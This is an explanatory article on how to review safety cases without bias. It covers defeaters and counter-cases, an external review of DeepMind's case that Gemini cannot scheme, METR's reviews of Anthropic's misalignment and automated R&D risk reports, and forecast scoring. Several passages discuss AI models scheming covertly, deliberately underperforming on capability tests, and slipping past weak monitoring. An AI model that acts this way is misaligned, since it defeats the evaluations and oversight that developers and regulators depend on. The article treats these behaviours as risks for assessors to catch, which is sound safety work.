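| Consistency scores | Unknown | Unknown, but they add information | No test on readers | 18 AI models |
| Confidence or accuracy for each case | Up | Better overall, worse when the AI is overconfident | Moderate: one experiment with a clear pattern | Online participants |
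| Declining to answer | Up among self-rated experts, possibly down among others | Not tested | Moderate for level of trust | Online participants |
| Accuracy scores for several AIs | No clear change | Better, but much less so when most AIs are bad | Fairly strong: one experiment with large effects | Online participants |
| Accuracy and data quality for several AIs | Up, but still too low | Much better | Weak: 30 people saw both | Online participants |
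| Showing how a model works | Little or none | Worse on unusual cases, unless a note flags them | Strong for this task: four experiments | Members of the public |
| An explanation that omits a forbidden factor | Sharply up | Worse | Moderate: one study with a very large effect | Experts in law and criminal justice |

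## How a review can be organised to correct for bias

In a safety case, the developer first claims that the system is safe enough and then gathers arguments and evidence for the claim. The reviewer reads them in the same order. Starting from the conclusion invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) states that confirmation bias in such documents has contributed to severe accidents.

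Selected evidence can mislead even when every item is true. Suppose a company has 20 tests, and an acceptable system passes each one 90% of the time while a bad system passes each one 50% of the time. If the company picks three tests in advance and the system passes them all, that result is about 5.8 times as likely for an acceptable system as for a bad one. A reviewer who was 50% sure that the system was acceptable should become 85% sure. But if the company runs all 20 tests and reports only three passes, she should stay at about 50%, because even a bad system almost always passes at least three tests out of 20. The reviewer would see the same three passes in both cases. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who are convinced that a system is safe may blame its failures on badly designed tests.

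The reviewer may then make things worse by staying too close to the claim she started from, as the Greek teachers seem to have done with the wrong score.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the claim

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for safety-critical systems, makes people look for reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a step in the argument. Suppose a safety case claims that a car recognises construction zones because it passed 500 tests in them. One defeater is that every test zone had cones, while some real closures have only signs. The developer can answer this with more tests, or narrow the claim. If neither is possible, the doubt stays on the record, and whoever approves the car has to accept the risk openly.

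Diemert and colleagues explain that engineers disagree about whether answering a defeater should make an assessor more confident than she was before it came up. Some think an answer only removes the doubt the defeater raised, while others want to give credit for the work of finding and answering it. Bayes' rule supports modest credit if the assessor already had in mind the fault it describes. If she is 90% sure that a system is acceptable, and half of her remaining doubt concerns one possible fault, ruling that fault out should make her about 95% sure (90/95). If she had never thought of the fault, she was probably too confident before, and a good answer may only bring her back to where she was.

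Another proposal is to report how many defeaters (specific doubts about the safety argument) the developer has answered, such as eight out of ten. This figure is easy to inflate by adding trivial doubts and answering them. It also gives an unanswered doubt about a car's brakes the same weight as one about its radio.

Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case fails. Doubts that seem minor when listed separately may prove serious when combined.

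Finally, Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence by how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. This is the same ratio that determined how far a crash in a construction zone should lower trust. It exposes evidence that sounds reassuring but would probably look the same if the system were dangerous.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled people to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

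Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Each began by reading the case alone and listing their doubts. The team then worked out ways the model might cause severe harm, checked each step of the argument, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases.

Reviewers are more likely to catch a flaw if they each read alone before discussing it. If six reviewers work independently and each has a 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will notice it. If they talk first and all follow the same person's lead, the chance may be much closer to 40%.

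For the same reason, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers analyse the risks themselves before they read the developer's analysis. They did not fully follow this advice, because everyone on the team had read DeepMind's paper before they began their own analysis. Their review therefore can't show how much the recommended order helps.

Many of the problems the reviewers found concerned what DeepMind was claiming. The paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An assessor can't choose an approval threshold without knowing how much harm is possible or how many people will use the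 system.

The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion limit, but the CrowdStrike failure is a counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. It is weaker evidence about scheming because it was an accident, which shows how much damage one bad change can do but not how easily someone could cause that damage on purpose.

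The reviewers found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims, such as that Gemini didn't reliably show the abilities the tests measured. The tests only weakly supported the broader claim that Gemini lacked those abilities in real use. An invented example shows how one result can support the two claims to different degrees. Suppose a model without some ability fails a test 95% of the time. A model that could show the ability under test conditions fails 30% of the time, and one that would show it only in real use, with better tools and more information, fails 60% of the time. After a failed test, someone who was 50% sure of each claim should be 76% sure of the narrow one but only 61% sure of the broad one.

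Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish such numbers because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Adding up overlapping tests would count evidence twice, which was the radiologists' mistake. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the tests from several angles, but not because the results were directly useful.

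One counter-case was that the tests couldn't support so broad a claim, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed. Another was that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it, although overseers suffer from automation bias and fatigue. The third was that testing a product is never enough by itself. In aviation and nuclear power, assessors also want evidence about the organisation that builds and runs the system.

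It is hard to tell how much the formal method contributed, because the reviewers had together noticed many of these problems on their first reading. Those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. But the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have taught them what to look for. When the team went back to its original list at the end, it found several significant doubts that the structured review had never developed. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. A team that uses a formal method should therefore keep its first impressions and check them again before it finishes.

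The review isn't an independent test of Assurance 2.0 either, because Bloomfield helped to invent it. The reviewers also held DeepMind's paper to the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the paper for such a decision or published it as research. If it was research, many of the gaps are much easier to excuse.

### A reviewer who sets out to find fault

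Barrett and colleagues write that they followed advice from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and approached the case with "the mindset of trying to show" that the system was unsafe to deploy. They consider this a powerful way to counter the developer's confirmation bias. It could also create the opposite bias, since a determined critic can find something wrong with almost any document.

Suppose a hostile reviewer finds a serious-looking flaw in 95% of the safety cases for bad systems and 80% of those for good ones. If an official starts out 50% sure that a system is acceptable, her confidence should fall only to 46% if the reviewer finds a flaw, but rise to 80% if the reviewer tries hard and finds nothing. So a clean report from a reviewer known to be hostile is quite informative. Because the existence of criticism from such a reviewer is only weak evidence, the official has to examine the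 criticism itself.

An assessor can correct for bias more easily if the person who looks for flaws doesn't also make the decision. The developer should have a chance to answer each defeater, and someone who wrote neither the safety case nor the counter-case should judge the answer. Barrett and colleagues had time for only one round. They point out that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

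A better test of this approach would use many safety cases, some with serious planted flaws and others that experts consider sound. Some reviewers would try to show that each system was unsafe, and others would judge the case without that aim. If the first group caught more of the planted flaws but also rejected more of the sound cases, they might only be stricter, which a test with a single safety case couldn't distinguish from better judgement.

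### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

A flaw in a safety case doesn't show that the system is dangerous, because people can argue badly for a true conclusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has agreed with that conclusion while finding flaws in the argument for it.

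METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Even if all 16 people in such a survey say that a model can't do a job, as many as 17% of similar staff might disagree. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

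Anthropic's next report covered misalignment, where a model has aims that its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

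This review was in some ways less thorough than the review of DeepMind's case. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. But METR gave its own view of the risk, which Barrett and colleagues didn't do for Gemini. An official who has to approve or refuse a model needs the reviewer's view of the risk as well as a list of flaws in the argument.

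Assessors need to know why a risk is low, because the reason may not apply to the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of being misaligned, and safeguards that would then fail 30% of the time. The risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06%. If the next model has a 90% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 5.4%, even though its alignment and safeguards are no worse. An assessor who remembers only that METR agreed the risk was low will be far too lenient with that model.

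Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about DeepMind's safety case. Models that plan well and understand their situation are more useful, so the developer is working to add some of the abilities whose absence made the model seem safe. A safety case should therefore state what result would invalidate it.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That may help find mistakes, but it can't replace an outside reviewer, because a misaligned model might be a poor judge of an argument about its own misalignment.

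In November, METR published a review of Anthropic's latest argument about automated research, this time with access to extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Giving a reviewer wider access doesn't necessarily let the public check the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Readers of such a review have to trust the reviewer's judgement. METR has repeatedly agreed that the risk was low, but this doesn't show how good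 its judgement is, because the risk may have been low each time, in which case a reviewer who always agreed would also have been right.

### Which remedies have been tested

Most of these remedies rest on engineers' experience rather than experiments. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, which include safety cases. The interviewees most often gained confidence in a case through peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred verbal judgements to numerical ones, and complained that the available methods added work, came with poor guidance, gave subjective results and might not be trustworthy. The researchers recruited people they knew professionally, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. They also can't establish whether the methods practitioners use work.

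The doubts about numbers seem justified. Some methods assign a probability to each piece of a safety case and combine them into a single figure for the main claim. If a case has 20 independent steps that must all hold, 95% confidence in each gives only 36% confidence in the conclusion, while 99% confidence gives 82%. Few experts can reliably tell a 95% claim from a 99% one. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several such methods, and mostly failed or got implausible results.

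In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and a different group of colleagues tried to assign probabilities to a frontier safety case which argued that a model lacked the ability to assist with cyberattacks. They also found it hard to produce meaningful numbers, although trying to do so could improve the safety case by making people examine it more closely. The reviewers of DeepMind's case reported similar findings a year later.

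Some experimental evidence supports arguing the opposite case. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had students with strong views on the death penalty read studies for and against it. Asking the students to be fair made little difference, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite result greatly reduced their bias. This is encouraging, but reading two short studies is much easier than reviewing a long safety case.

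Some evidence also supports making one's own judgement first, which helped people in the apartment experiments correct the transparent model's mistakes. But an early judgement can itself become an anchor, as it may have for some of the Danish doctors. A reviewer should probably list the risks she sees before she reads the developer's list, but put off any verdict on the system.

No experiment seems to have tested whether defeaters or full counter-cases help reviewers tell good safety cases from bad ones. Both are still worth using where a mistake could do serious harm, since writing a doubt down at least makes it harder to forget. But an agency that adopts them should check whether its decisions improve.

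### Scoring assessors' forecasts

An agency can check its assessors' judgement by having them write down forecasts and scoring them later. Each forecast needs a probability, a date and an event that anyone could recognise, for example "a 90% chance that this program detects at least 85% of tumours in an independent test by next June". The agency can't score "likely to perform well" or METR's word "plausible".

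The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. On average, people score best by stating the probability they believe. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she says 90%.

Suppose three officials each forecast whether 100 systems will pass an independent test, and 80 of them do:

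| Official | Forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% for every system | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 95% for 80 systems, of which 76 pass; 20% for the other 20, of which 4 pass | 0.07 | 0 | 0.09 |
| F | 75% and 10% for the same two groups as E | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The score breaks down into parts:

Brier score = 0.16 + miscalibration − resolution

The 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, the score of someone who knows only that 80% of systems pass. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the official's forecasts and how often those systems passed. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group passed and the overall 80%, so it measures how well the official sorts the systems.

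F sorts the systems as well as E but is too pessimistic. F could improve just by learning that systems rated at 75% pass 95% of the time, whereas D, who doesn't sort them at all, needs better evidence or more skill.

An official's approval threshold doesn't affect these scores. If she records the threshold next to each forecast, her superiors can see whether they disagree with her about the system or about how much risk to accept.

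An assessor can also use forecasts to check whether companies' files are misleading her. She can make one forecast after her own analysis and another after reading the company's file. If her second forecasts tend to score worse than her first, she is giving the files too much weight or the companies are skilled at selecting favourable evidence.

An agency can also score forecasts about systems it refuses if it asks about events that will happen whatever it decides, such as the result of a retest by another laboratory or the system's record in a country that has approved it. It also needs many forecasts, because the gap between D and E could easily arise by luck over 20 forecasts but would be unlikely to over 100. An official who handles only a few files a year could make several forecasts about each. Officials should also be compared on the same files, or those with the easiest ones will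 look the most skilled.

Forecasts of catastrophes are almost impossible to score. If an evaluator puts the risk at one in ten million per year and nothing happens, she has learned almost nothing about whether the true figure was one in a thousand. She can instead forecast more common events related to the risk, such as whether the next model will cross a warning threshold within six months, or whether a developer's monitoring will catch a set of planted failures. A good record on these forecasts would be a reason to trust her reviews more, though she might still be badly wrong about an event that has never happened.
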